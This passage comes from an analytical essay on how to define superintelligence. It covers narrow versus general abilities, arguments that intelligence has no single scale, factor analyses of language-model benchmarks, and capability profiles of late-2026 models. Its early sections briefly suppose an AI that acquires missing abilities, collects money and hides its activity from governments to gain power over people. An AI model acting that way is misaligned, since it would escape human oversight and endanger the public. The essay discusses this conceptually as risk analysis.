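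The narrow view therefore often assumes more breadth than it seems to. The systems in its most persuasive examples are far better than humans in one or two domains and about as good as an ordinary person in many others. Carlsmith makes part of this explicit by restricting his argument about existential risk to systems that also make plans and have "strategic awareness", meaning that their models of the world represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining power over people. AlphaGo does not qualify because its models are limited to the Go board. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon likewise hold that a game-playing system would have to take into account more than the game before it became dangerous.

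People who own and direct a system can supply the abilities it lacks. A program that finds flaws in software but cannot plan anything might be very dangerous if an intelligence service used it. That danger is a good reason to restrict who can use the program, but a weak reason to call it superintelligent, because the power belongs to the service and the program together.

### The objection from the weakest ability

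Opponents of the narrow view can reply that acting in the world takes many abilities at once, so the weakest of them limits what a system can achieve. Bostrom raises a version of this objection to his own example of the engineering AI. The AI might need a wide range of skills to have the technology superpower at all, because to be useful it might have to understand what its users want, predict how its designs will behave outside a simulation, deal with unexpected faults and obtain materials.

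A single weakness could greatly reduce a system's chance of completing a plan. Suppose a plan has six steps, each requiring a different ability. If a system succeeds at five of them 99 percent of the time each but at the sixth only 10 percent of the time, the whole plan works about 9.5 percent of the time. Raising its success rate at each of the first five steps to 99.9 percent increases this only to just under 10 percent, while raising its success rate at the weak step to 50 percent would increase it to about 48 percent.

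The calculation assumes that the system gets one chance at each step and cannot bypass any step. If it could try the weak step 20 times, with independent results, it would have about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The objection is therefore strongest where a single failure ruins the whole plan, as when a conspirator approaches the wrong person. It is much weaker in hacking, where an attacker can often fail hundreds of times before anyone notices.

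Opposition matters for the same reason. Bostrom says that if a system has no competitors, its initial level of ability makes little difference above some minimum, because it has time to acquire what it lacks. A system with competitors has to acquire those abilities before they stop it or catch up. A government that noticed an AI collecting money and recruiting researchers would presumably try to intervene. So the conversion argument works best for a system that faces little resistance or can hide what it is doing, and hiding takes some social skill.

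### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent example shows that ability in one domain can have far-reaching consequences. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, and many of its methods depend on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed.

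ABC News (2026) reports in *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* that online banking, private messages, hospital records and critical infrastructure depend on encryption. Stronger encryption later cannot protect messages already intercepted, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is unaffected by the new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

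An equally deep result about knots or prime gaps would probably not have changed any government's timetable. This discovery did because much of the modern world relies on the kind of mathematics it concerns. That reliance can change, so a list of powerful domains can't be permanent. Once everyone has moved to the new encryption methods, the same discovery will be useful mainly for reading old messages.

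This case supports the claim that superiority in a single domain can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that a narrow system can achieve that superiority. Anthropic and OpenAI have not described the models involved, and both companies' leading models are general-purpose. They also have not said how much of the work the models did without help. CyberScoop reported that in an earlier case, an Anthropic model and a human researcher together found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, that halved the effective strength of its keys.

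The discovery also did not give any AI system power over anyone. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to them, and nothing they have published suggests that a model tried to use them. A weakness is also not the same as a working attack. Two days before the joint statement, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they have not named the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are.

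Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. But he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said it would remain "the domain of national security", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He did not explain why. If exploiting the weaknesses takes a state's resources, mathematical skill alone is not enough to exploit them, as the objection from the weakest ability would imply.

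The two companies made their discoveries separately, so if they found the same weaknesses, neither had the exclusive lead that Bostrom's definition of a superpower requires. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that US agencies nevertheless referred to "American SI companies", with SI short for Super Intelligence. That is a label for an industry and doesn't establish whether any of its models meets a particular definition.

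### Specialised superintelligence as a goal

Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, follow Bostrom in allowing "domain-specific" superintelligences, and count Deep Blue and AlphaZero, a Google program that plays Go, chess and shogi, as examples. Microsoft also uses the word in this narrow sense. Since 2025 it has used the phrase "medical superintelligence" for its goal of AI that diagnoses illness better than expert doctors.

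A domain's name does not always make clear how narrow the domain is. Erler and Müller discuss a proposed AI adviser that would work out, better than any human moral expert, what a person's own values imply in a given situation. They think it would not have to be an AGI. But moral problems arise in medicine, business and family life, and an adviser that outdid every expert on all of these problems would need to know a great deal about each field. "Medical superintelligence" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean a system that reads case histories superbly or one that can also win a frightened patient's trust.

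Belova, Kansal and colleagues at Princeton University make the most ambitious proposal in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026). They want to replace the pursuit of one giant general model with many small ones, each superhuman in its own field. They argue that ever-larger models use too much energy and still reason poorly in fields that lack the clear formal structure of mathematics and programming. They propose writing down a field's structure explicitly, for example as a network of linked medical facts, and generating training exercises from it. A small model trained this way could run on a phone.

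These specialists would work together in "societies". A small general-purpose model would divide each question into parts and send them to the relevant specialists. To assess a new drug, for instance, it might query a legal model and a biochemistry model, which would then reconcile their findings. Belova and colleagues expect that such a society could approach the breadth of AGI as it gained members. The society as a whole might eventually meet the breadth condition even if no single member did. Whether that would make it a superintelligence depends on whether a society counts as one system, a question that Bostrom answered differently in 1998 and 2014.

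The model that assigns questions to the specialists could be the weak point, because a good legal model doesn't help if legal problems go to the biochemistry model. The assigning model has to classify each problem and detect when none of the specialists can handle it, which is hard for a small model with only general training.

People who want to build specialised systems and people who fear them disagree about how likely such systems are to stay specialised. Erler and Müller wonder whether narrow superintelligences could coexist stably for long, or whether AGI would soon follow. This may depend on the speciality. A system for reading X-rays has no obvious way to acquire political skill, whereas a system for AI research does. Carlsmith sees an advantage in specialisation, because highly specialised systems may have less need to plan or to understand how power works. But he adds that a combination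 of them might do both, even if no single system does.

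## The view that intelligence has no single scale to set a threshold on

A system that is superb at biology and poor at bookkeeping is easy to describe one domain at a time, but it is much harder to say how intelligent it is overall. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any overall figure would be arbitrary. They reject what they call the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. On this model, apes are smarter than cats, humans are smarter than apes, and AI moves up the same scale from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. Some predictions of an intelligence explosion also rely on the model, because intelligence can grow exponentially only if it is a quantity.

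The writer Kevin Kelly raised a similar objection earlier on his blog, The Technium, and used it to argue that a takeover by superhuman AI is a myth. His conclusion does not follow, because a machine can be dangerous even if its intelligence cannot be placed on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not draw that conclusion, and they expect AI to far exceed humans in some domains.

### Problems with "human level"

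Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human level a shifting, vague and "arguably unprincipled" standard. It shifts because people revise it when machines reach it. Mastery of chess, for example, seemed a pinnacle of human intellect until computers achieved it. The shifting is the easiest of these problems to fix, since one could write down a test in advance and stick to it.

Vagueness is harder to remove. Suppose someone divides all cognitive work into types of task, weights each type, and combines a system's results into one number, perhaps with a penalty for serious incompetence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there will always be another scoring method, about as plausible, that gives a very different number. For example, Fourati calculates two figures for GPT-5, 58 percent and 24 percent, from the same ten scores.

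They call the standard unprincipled because it favours what humans happen to be good at. Humans learn languages easily but reason badly about abstract propositions, and cannot sense electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so they could be the benchmark instead.

This last complaint is weak against definitions that openly refer to human interests, as Bostrom's arguably does. Anyone who wants to know whether a machine could replace or overpower people has a good reason to use a human list of tasks. Avoiding human bias also doesn't require giving up the category of general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a *Nature* commentary that also warns against anthropocentrism but concludes that some AI systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

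### Why the weights are arbitrary

If all cognitive tasks measured one underlying quantity, the weights would not be arbitrary, because the tasks that measured it best would count most. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a quantity exists. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but they see no clear reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles. How closely abilities go together is partly an empirical question.

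Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider a system's intelligence more general the more kinds of goals it can achieve by using information, and the more kinds of environments it can achieve them in. This is close to the idea behind the Legg-Hutter score. But while Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, Chilson and Schwitzgebel think nobody can list and weight all the possible goals and environments without making arbitrary choices. The same problem arises in weighing knowledge against the ability to learn, since there is no neutral way to compare a system that knows a great deal but adapts slowly with one that knows little but adapts fast.

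Ranking systems on each test and counting each ranking as one vote can fail as a way to avoid weights. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows how, using published results for language models on 57 subjects. The table gives the rankings of three older models in formal logic.

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
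| Brevity of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote produces a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging the ranks avoids cycles, but it can make the order of two models depend on which others are in the comparison. In world history, adding a weak model, Llama-2, reversed the order of Claude-3-Opus and GPT-3.5, although neither had changed. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

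These examples illustrate a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. With three or more candidates, no method of combining voters' rankings can always produce a consistent overall ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two candidates without regard to the others, and avoid giving one voter all the power.

Speed and brevity are not cognitive domains, so the examples reveal little about how often rankings of abilities would conflict. Arrow's theorem also assumes that any pattern of rankings can occur, and Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting works well if the rankings have enough structure. One such structure exists when the models can be arranged in a line so that, on each measure, models rank lower the further they are in either direction from the top-ranked model. The rankings had this structure in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations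 of models and measures that Gordienko and colleagues tested. But even when majority voting produces no cycles, the result depends on which measures are included. A test suite with five mathematics tests and one test of persuasion gives mathematics five times the weight of persuasion.

### Savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider. Her *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) uses "hyperintelligent" for two kinds of AI. A superintelligence outsmarts humans in every way, while a *savant system* far exceeds them in some ways but has significant deficits in others. She classed the chatbots of the time as savant systems. They could write ten pages in seconds, drawing on much of the internet, but they made up answers and agreed with users too readily.

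In her view these chatbots were already general intelligences, as dogs and octopuses are, because they combined information from different senses and subjects and responded flexibly to new situations. They were not what she calls "strict AGI", meaning AI whose cognitive abilities are indistinguishable from those of a normal human. She thinks AI may never pass through that stage, because developers would have to weaken the skills at which their systems already beat people and have no reason to do so just to meet a definition. People who treat strict AGI as a necessary step towards superintelligence could therefore miss "a phenomenon right before our eyes". A savant system might overcome its deficits and become superintelligent without ever being humanlike.

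The warning applies less strongly to the definition from Genewein and colleagues, which sets AGI at the median human level but does not require a humanlike mix of abilities. Someone using this definition would not be waiting for a system that imitates a human, but might still wait too long if a powerful system kept failing at ordinary tasks.

Schneider's argument would work even if intelligence did have a single scale, since a system could reach the human level overall with a very different mix of abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbing a mountain, where every hiker who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark, but not by the same path. They go further than Schneider by denying that there is a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark, and they propose dropping the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object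 separately to treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of AI research, which they think makes it harder for researchers to justify their goals.

In place of the sequence, Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish *familiar intelligence*, which resembles typical human thinking in its behavior or inner workings, from *strange intelligence*, which does not. These terms cannot replace the old ones because they describe similarity to human thinking, not ability. An octopus has strange intelligence, for example, but not the level of ability that calls for safety planning.

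### What one failure or one test score can show

If intelligence has many dimensions, a ridiculous mistake, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, shows on its own only that a system has a specific weakness. The same mistake would be strong evidence that the system is nowhere near human intelligence if intelligence were a single quantity, just as a high jumper who cannot clear one metre will not clear two.

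Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the *adversarial image*, a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, but an image-recognition program mislabels it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the data that people cannot see, whereas some researchers had taken such errors as proof that the programs had not learned the concepts at all. Humans have blind spots too, and nobody concludes from optical illusions that people lack general intelligence.

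High scores are equally weak evidence. In people, skill at IQ test puzzles may go with a wider set of abilities, which would make the test a useful shortcut. There is no reason to assume the same link holds in a machine with a different structure. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this obviously does not make them AGI.

They are right about single results, but a system's defenders could use the point as an excuse by calling every failure strange. Failures at many unrelated tasks are good evidence that a system lacks breadth. A blind spot can also matter a great deal in practice, even if it is weak evidence about general ability, because an opponent who discovers it can exploit it repeatedly.

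### Comparisons that need no weights

Some comparisons survive these objections. If System A does better than System B in every domain, A ranks higher however one weights the domains. This *dominance* reply applies to many other concepts. Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, point out that how democratic a country is depends on its elections, voter turnout, civil liberties and courts. A country that does better in all these respects is more democratic, and hard cases elsewhere are no reason to abandon the word "democratic". D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, compare the problem to voting. One way to escape Arrow's theorem is to accept that some pairs have no ranking, and to rank one thing above another only when it does at least as well in every respect and better in at least one.

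This reply succeeds for the strictest form of the breadth condition. A machine like Good's, which surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, ranks above every human however the activities are weighted and however strange its thinking is. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that several approaches allow an AI to be radically non-human and still compare it with humans on dimensions such as planning or scientific ability.

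Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is unlikely, because they expect humans to keep some advantages as long as our architecture differs from that of AI. This prediction does not follow from the lack of a single scale. A different architecture is a reason to expect an uneven profile, but even the lowest point of that profile can be above the human level. For example, a pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, but people cannot beat it at any kind of long multiplication.

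Dominance cannot rank a system against humans if it leads in 99 domains and trails in one, so the reply does not cover definitions that say "virtually all". If two systems were equally likely to lead in each of ten domains, and the results were independent, the chance that one of them would lead in all ten would be 1 in 512. Real abilities are not independent, so dominance is probably more common than that, but it becomes rarer as the list of domains grows.

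Each domain's score also depends on how its parts are weighted. Mathematics includes algebra and geometry, among other subjects, so a system may lead in mathematics only under one way of combining them. Dividing the domains more finely removes these hidden weights but makes exceptions more likely. Leike and Hutter proved that at the limit, when every computable environment counts, neither of two agents can dominate the other if they ever choose different actions, however foolish one of them is. One can construct an environment that treats them alike until their actions differ, then gives the first agent full reward forever and the second nothing. Another environment does the reverse.

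To use the dominance reply, someone has to exclude such contrived environments and choose which domains matter. They don't have to decide how much weight each domain gets, but the list is still a human choice of the kind that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe.

Dominance also ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are, while definitions of superintelligence require a system to be *far* ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of breakfast, where oatmeal may be clearly better than cereal although nobody can say how much better. A definition can avoid this problem by stating a margin within each domain in ordinary units, as Genewein and colleagues do with numbers of experts and years of work.

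### When the gap is large

Genewein and colleagues see intelligence as a continuum and argue that the exact scores at which AGI and ASI begin do not matter as long as the difference between them is significant. They also argue that a general measure can rise smoothly as computing power increases, at least for ideal algorithms, even when abilities and progress are uneven.

A simple calculation partly supports them. Suppose humans score 100 in each of ten domains, and a system scores 50 in one domain and the same score, above 100, in each of the other nine. The table shows how much of the total weight the weak domain needs for humans and the system to have equal weighted averages, if the other nine domains share the remaining weight equally.

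| Way of combining scores | System scores 120 in the other nine | System scores 1,000 in the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 29% | 95% |
| Geometric mean | 21% | 77% |
| Harmonic mean | 14% | 47% |
| Lowest score only | Humans always lead | Humans always lead |

If the system's lead is small, a moderate change in the weights can reverse the result. If its lead is tenfold, it comes out ahead on all three averages unless one domain in ten gets nearly half the weight or more, so people who disagree about the weights can still agree about the result. This assumes that the scores are meaningful numbers and that a single serious weakness is not decisive. Weights as extreme as those Leike and Hutter constructed can still reverse the result, so someone has to decide, at least roughly, which weightings are reasonable.

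The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a similar position in a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who denied that superintelligence is a coherent concept. Aaronson said he could not give necessary and sufficient conditions for superintelligence, but that he would say it had been achieved if an AI did certain things. Most vague concepts can be applied to clear cases in this way without a strict definition. But recognizing clear cases is of limited use to someone who has to make decisions about a system before it becomes one.

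### Deciding when to act

Knowing that intelligence has many dimensions does not much help a government or company decide whether to restrict a system. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view allows more specific guidance, because they hold that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. An official can therefore choose particular goals, such as breaking into computer networks or designing pathogens, and set a threshold for each. If crossing any one of them triggers a safeguard, nobody has to weigh the abilities against each other. The thresholds will be somewhat arbitrary, but so are speed limits, which still usually make roads safer.

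Separate thresholds can miss a system that stays just below all of them but is dangerous because it combines several abilities. To catch it, testers have to judge combinations, which brings back some of the weighting the list was supposed to avoid. Separate thresholds can also miss abilities that nobody thought to list, which is a serious problem if AI is as strange as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect. Testers would need to look well beyond the tasks people find impressive, and to treat an unexpected strength as a reason for more tests even when the same system makes childish mistakes.

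## Whether strong abilities come together or separately

The choice between the broad and narrow definitions matters mainly if a machine can be very strong in one area but not in most others. Existing AI models provide some evidence on whether that is possible. Test results show which of their abilities rise together, and a few researchers have tried to remove one ability while keeping the rest.

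### The common factor in test scores

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, explains the pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies this kind of analysis to language models, treating each model like a person who has taken a set of tests.

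The analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per test. The analyst rescales each column so that its average is 0 and all columns have the same spread, then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the *common factor*. Its share of the total variation shows how well one number per model can stand in for the whole table. If every pair of tests is equally correlated, the share is:

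share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

K is the number of tests and r is the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. Five tests with a correlation of 0.71 give a share of 77 percent. Five unrelated tests still give 20 percent, or slightly more in a small sample, where some tests will correlate by chance.

A factor's share of the variation therefore means little without a comparison to random data. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), one factor accounts for 81.5 percent of the variation among 83 models in six creative domains, while in random tables of the same size the largest factor stayed below about 26 percent in 95 cases out of 100. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for ten widely used tests of reasoning and practical skills, using factor analysis, a related method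 that excludes variation unique to a single test.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024, as Krakauer reports it | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 domains | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In people, the common factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores, a smaller share than in models. Abilities on these tests are therefore more closely correlated across models than across people.

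The research group Epoch AI reaches much the same conclusion from a broader set of benchmarks. According to its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single number per model closely reproduces results on 39 benchmarks. In a separate analysis, it found that scores on benchmarks from different categories correlate almost as strongly (median 0.68) as scores on benchmarks from the same category (median 0.79). So a model that ranks high in mathematics will probably rank high in programming too.

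Some studies find more than one factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70 percent of the variation in its data to the first factor, but up to three factors explain more than chance would. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three factors, for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. These factors were correlated, so the result does not show that the abilities are independent.

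### What the correlations leave open

Part of the correlation comes from progress over time. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a sample that mixes old and new models will show high correlations whatever the tests measure. Krakauer corrected for this by estimating how fast scores on each test rose and subtracting the trend. The common factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, which is still high. But the correction does not remove differences in size and training budget between models released at the same time, and a large model can beat a small one at nearly everything.

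Krakauer also argues that the common factor has been weakening as developers specialise. On a set of four tests, its share was 92 percent among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64 percent among those released since September 2024. The later group contains only four models, too few to establish a trend. Recent models also score close to the maximum on older tests, and correlations tend to fall when scores bunch together, even if nothing else has changed.

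Another part of his evidence is weaker than it looks. After he subtracted the common factor from the scores on five tests, seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, but the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If all tests have about equal weight in the factor, as they do here, each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, and five such quantities with equal spread have an average correlation of −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with hard science questions, and school arithmetic with writing code.

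The most important limitation is that, even with perfect data, the analysis cannot detect a weakness that all the models share. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 in mathematics and 2, 4 and 6 in remembering past conversations, and an ordinary adult scores 60 in both. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all of the variation. Yet every model is far better at mathematics than at remembering, and the best model beats the adult at mathematics but scores far below the adult at remembering. The analysis cannot detect this because the rescaling removes each test's average. If all the models scored zero at remembering, that test would not vary and would drop out of the analysis.

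A common factor therefore shows that models that outperform other models in one domain tend to outperform them in others. It doesn't show whether a model that surpasses humans in one domain also surpasses them in others, which requires comparing the model with humans in each domain.

The factor also doesn't explain why abilities rise together. Some psychologists think that *g* is a real mental capacity, while others see it as a statistical summary of many overlapping processes. Krakauer points out that language models also share much of their training data and a basic design, and that their developers optimise them for well-known tests. Most large developers are trying to improve many abilities at once, so the correlations are weak evidence about what someone could build by trying to make a system that is brilliant at engineering and nothing else.

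### Ten abilities, scored separately

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models with humans one ability at a time. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as wide-ranging and skilled as a well-educated adult's. Its ten areas of ability come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from more than a century of factor analysis of human test scores. Each area is worth 10 points, so a system that can do everything on the list scores 100.

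| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The points within each area are divided among narrower abilities. For storing memories, 4 points are for linking pieces of information, such as a face and a name, 3 for remembering the gist of a story or film, and 3 for exact recall. A typical task is to summarise the end of a novel draft that the user shared the day before. The tests describe tasks instead of using a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but different examiners may arrive at different totals.

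The total more than doubled between the two models, but all of the increase came from seven areas. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change. An analysis of correlations would have shown general progress, whereas the comparison with humans shows that some gaps stayed as wide as before despite two years of rapid improvement.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that strengths can hide such gaps, an effect they call "capability contortions". A model that cannot store memories can reread a very long record of earlier work each time someone uses it. One that recalls facts unreliably can search the internet. These workarounds are often good enough, but rereading takes a lot of computation, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to fail on tasks that build up weeks of context. Whether a workaround counts as having the ability depends on what the definition is for. For an employer,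 it may be enough that a system can recall last week's meeting by any method.

The earlier objections to averages also apply to the equal weights. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90 overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also put AI that could create a pandemic or wage cyberwarfare in separate categories and say it may arrive before AGI.

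GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and these scores are out of date. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd expects the later GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, when it runs with software that lets it act as an agent. That is an informal judgement, but current models may no longer score zero for memory.

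### Measuring unevenness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of human scores, which measures how much people differ. A result of 2 means the model is two standard deviations above the average person or, for some tasks, the average expert. They limit results to a range such as −3 to 3 so that one extraordinary ability doesn't outweigh the rest. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of a model's results across all tasks.

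They illustrate the method with two Google models and two tasks.

| Model | Competition mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, and its performance is more even because it improved more on the task where its predecessor was weaker. It is still uneven but scores above the human average on both tasks, so unevenness alone does not prevent a system from meeting the breadth condition. Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an example, and two tasks are far too few to support general conclusions about these models.

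The cap makes the index less useful for superintelligence. A system that was 50 standard deviations above humans in chemistry and 3 above them in persuasion would score 3 on both and count as perfectly even. Raising the cap would reveal the difference, but it is unclear what 50 standard deviations means when no person is anywhere near that level.

Morris and colleagues think of AGI as a floor of general ability with spikes rising above it. In their view, a higher floor makes dangerous spikes more likely because complex actions, such as planning a biological attack, combine several abilities. Strong abilities would then come partly together, since a spike would need some general competence. They also think a system with a low floor is unlikely to have large effects even if it is excellent at mathematics. This agrees with the earlier point that the most persuasive examples of narrow superintelligence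 assume considerable ordinary competence.

Some researchers expect models' abilities to stay uneven but acknowledge that the unevenness may be temporary, since a sufficiently advanced system might learn to correct its own deficits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a system ahead of humans in 80 percent of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the remaining 20 percent contain. If the missing abilities include learning, the system cannot learn the others.

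### The profile of models in late 2026

By late 2026, the best models could do many calculations that had recently required a specialist. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from experts in eleven areas of theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring speciality considerably longer. With internet access but no human hints, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 98 percent of the problems at an average cost of under $3. Without internet access, it solved 92 percent.

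The result also concerns breadth, because the problems range from fluid flow to black holes. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them. Within this kind of work, strength in one speciality came with strength in nearly all the others.

The ability to solve these problems did not come with all the other abilities physicists need. The problems mostly require known techniques in a slightly new setting, and none was an important open question. AI agents had by then solved famous open problems in mathematics, but Chandra and colleagues knew of no comparable breakthrough by autonomous agents in theoretical physics. Their explanation is that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research. Physicists first have to construct a theory, decide which questions are worth asking about it, and turn those questions into calculations.

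Models show a similar gap in AI research. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of its gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

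In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Training methods may help explain this gap. Developers can automatically reward a model for a correct sum or a program that passes its tests, and can do so millions of times. They have no equally easy way to reward a good choice of research question, whose value may take years to emerge. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on verifiable rewards could make models more jagged. The size of the gap is also hard to measure, because there is no agreed way to score open-ended work.

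If this account is right, the usual lists of domains divide abilities in the wrong place. "Physics" and "AI research" would each include one of the models' greatest strengths and one of their weaknesses. A system might be far ahead of humans in the checkable half of every subject and behind them in the other half. Its result on a test of breadth would then depend on which half the examiners tested, and the checkable half would be much easier to test.

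Scores for the same model can look more uneven than its abilities are. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists scores for GPT-6 Astra of 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which involves operating a computer, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. These percentages are not on a common scale. Hardly anyone could solve even one problem from that tier of FrontierMath, so 97.6 percent there could be superhuman, and 50 percent on an easier test could be too, depending on how well people do on it. A profile of a model's abilities therefore needs a human score for each test, as in the method that Morris and colleagues propose.

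The test ARC-AGI-3 has such a baseline. In it, a system must work out the goal and rules of unfamiliar game-like environments by acting, without instructions. AGI Society reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an almost all-or-nothing pattern in which the best models generally act about as efficiently as people once they grasp how an environment works.

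But Astra's overall score was 62.7 percent in the standard test setup and 99.9 percent in one adapted for OpenAI's models, which keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its result at maximum effort in the standard one. Its lower score in the standard setup was largely due to difficulty carrying information forward, which fairly simple software fixed, rather than a weakness at exploring new environments.

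Gaps can also close quickly without such help. In the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7 percent, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. Other gaps may last longer. In July 2026, before Astra's release, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game and concluded that AI struggles to learn from experience. Learning the rules of a small environment within one session is easier than improving over many attempts at a hard game, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

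### Removing one area of knowledge

Developers normally try to add abilities to a model, so its gaps show only what they have not yet managed to add. Experiments that remove something from a model test more directly whether abilities depend on one another.

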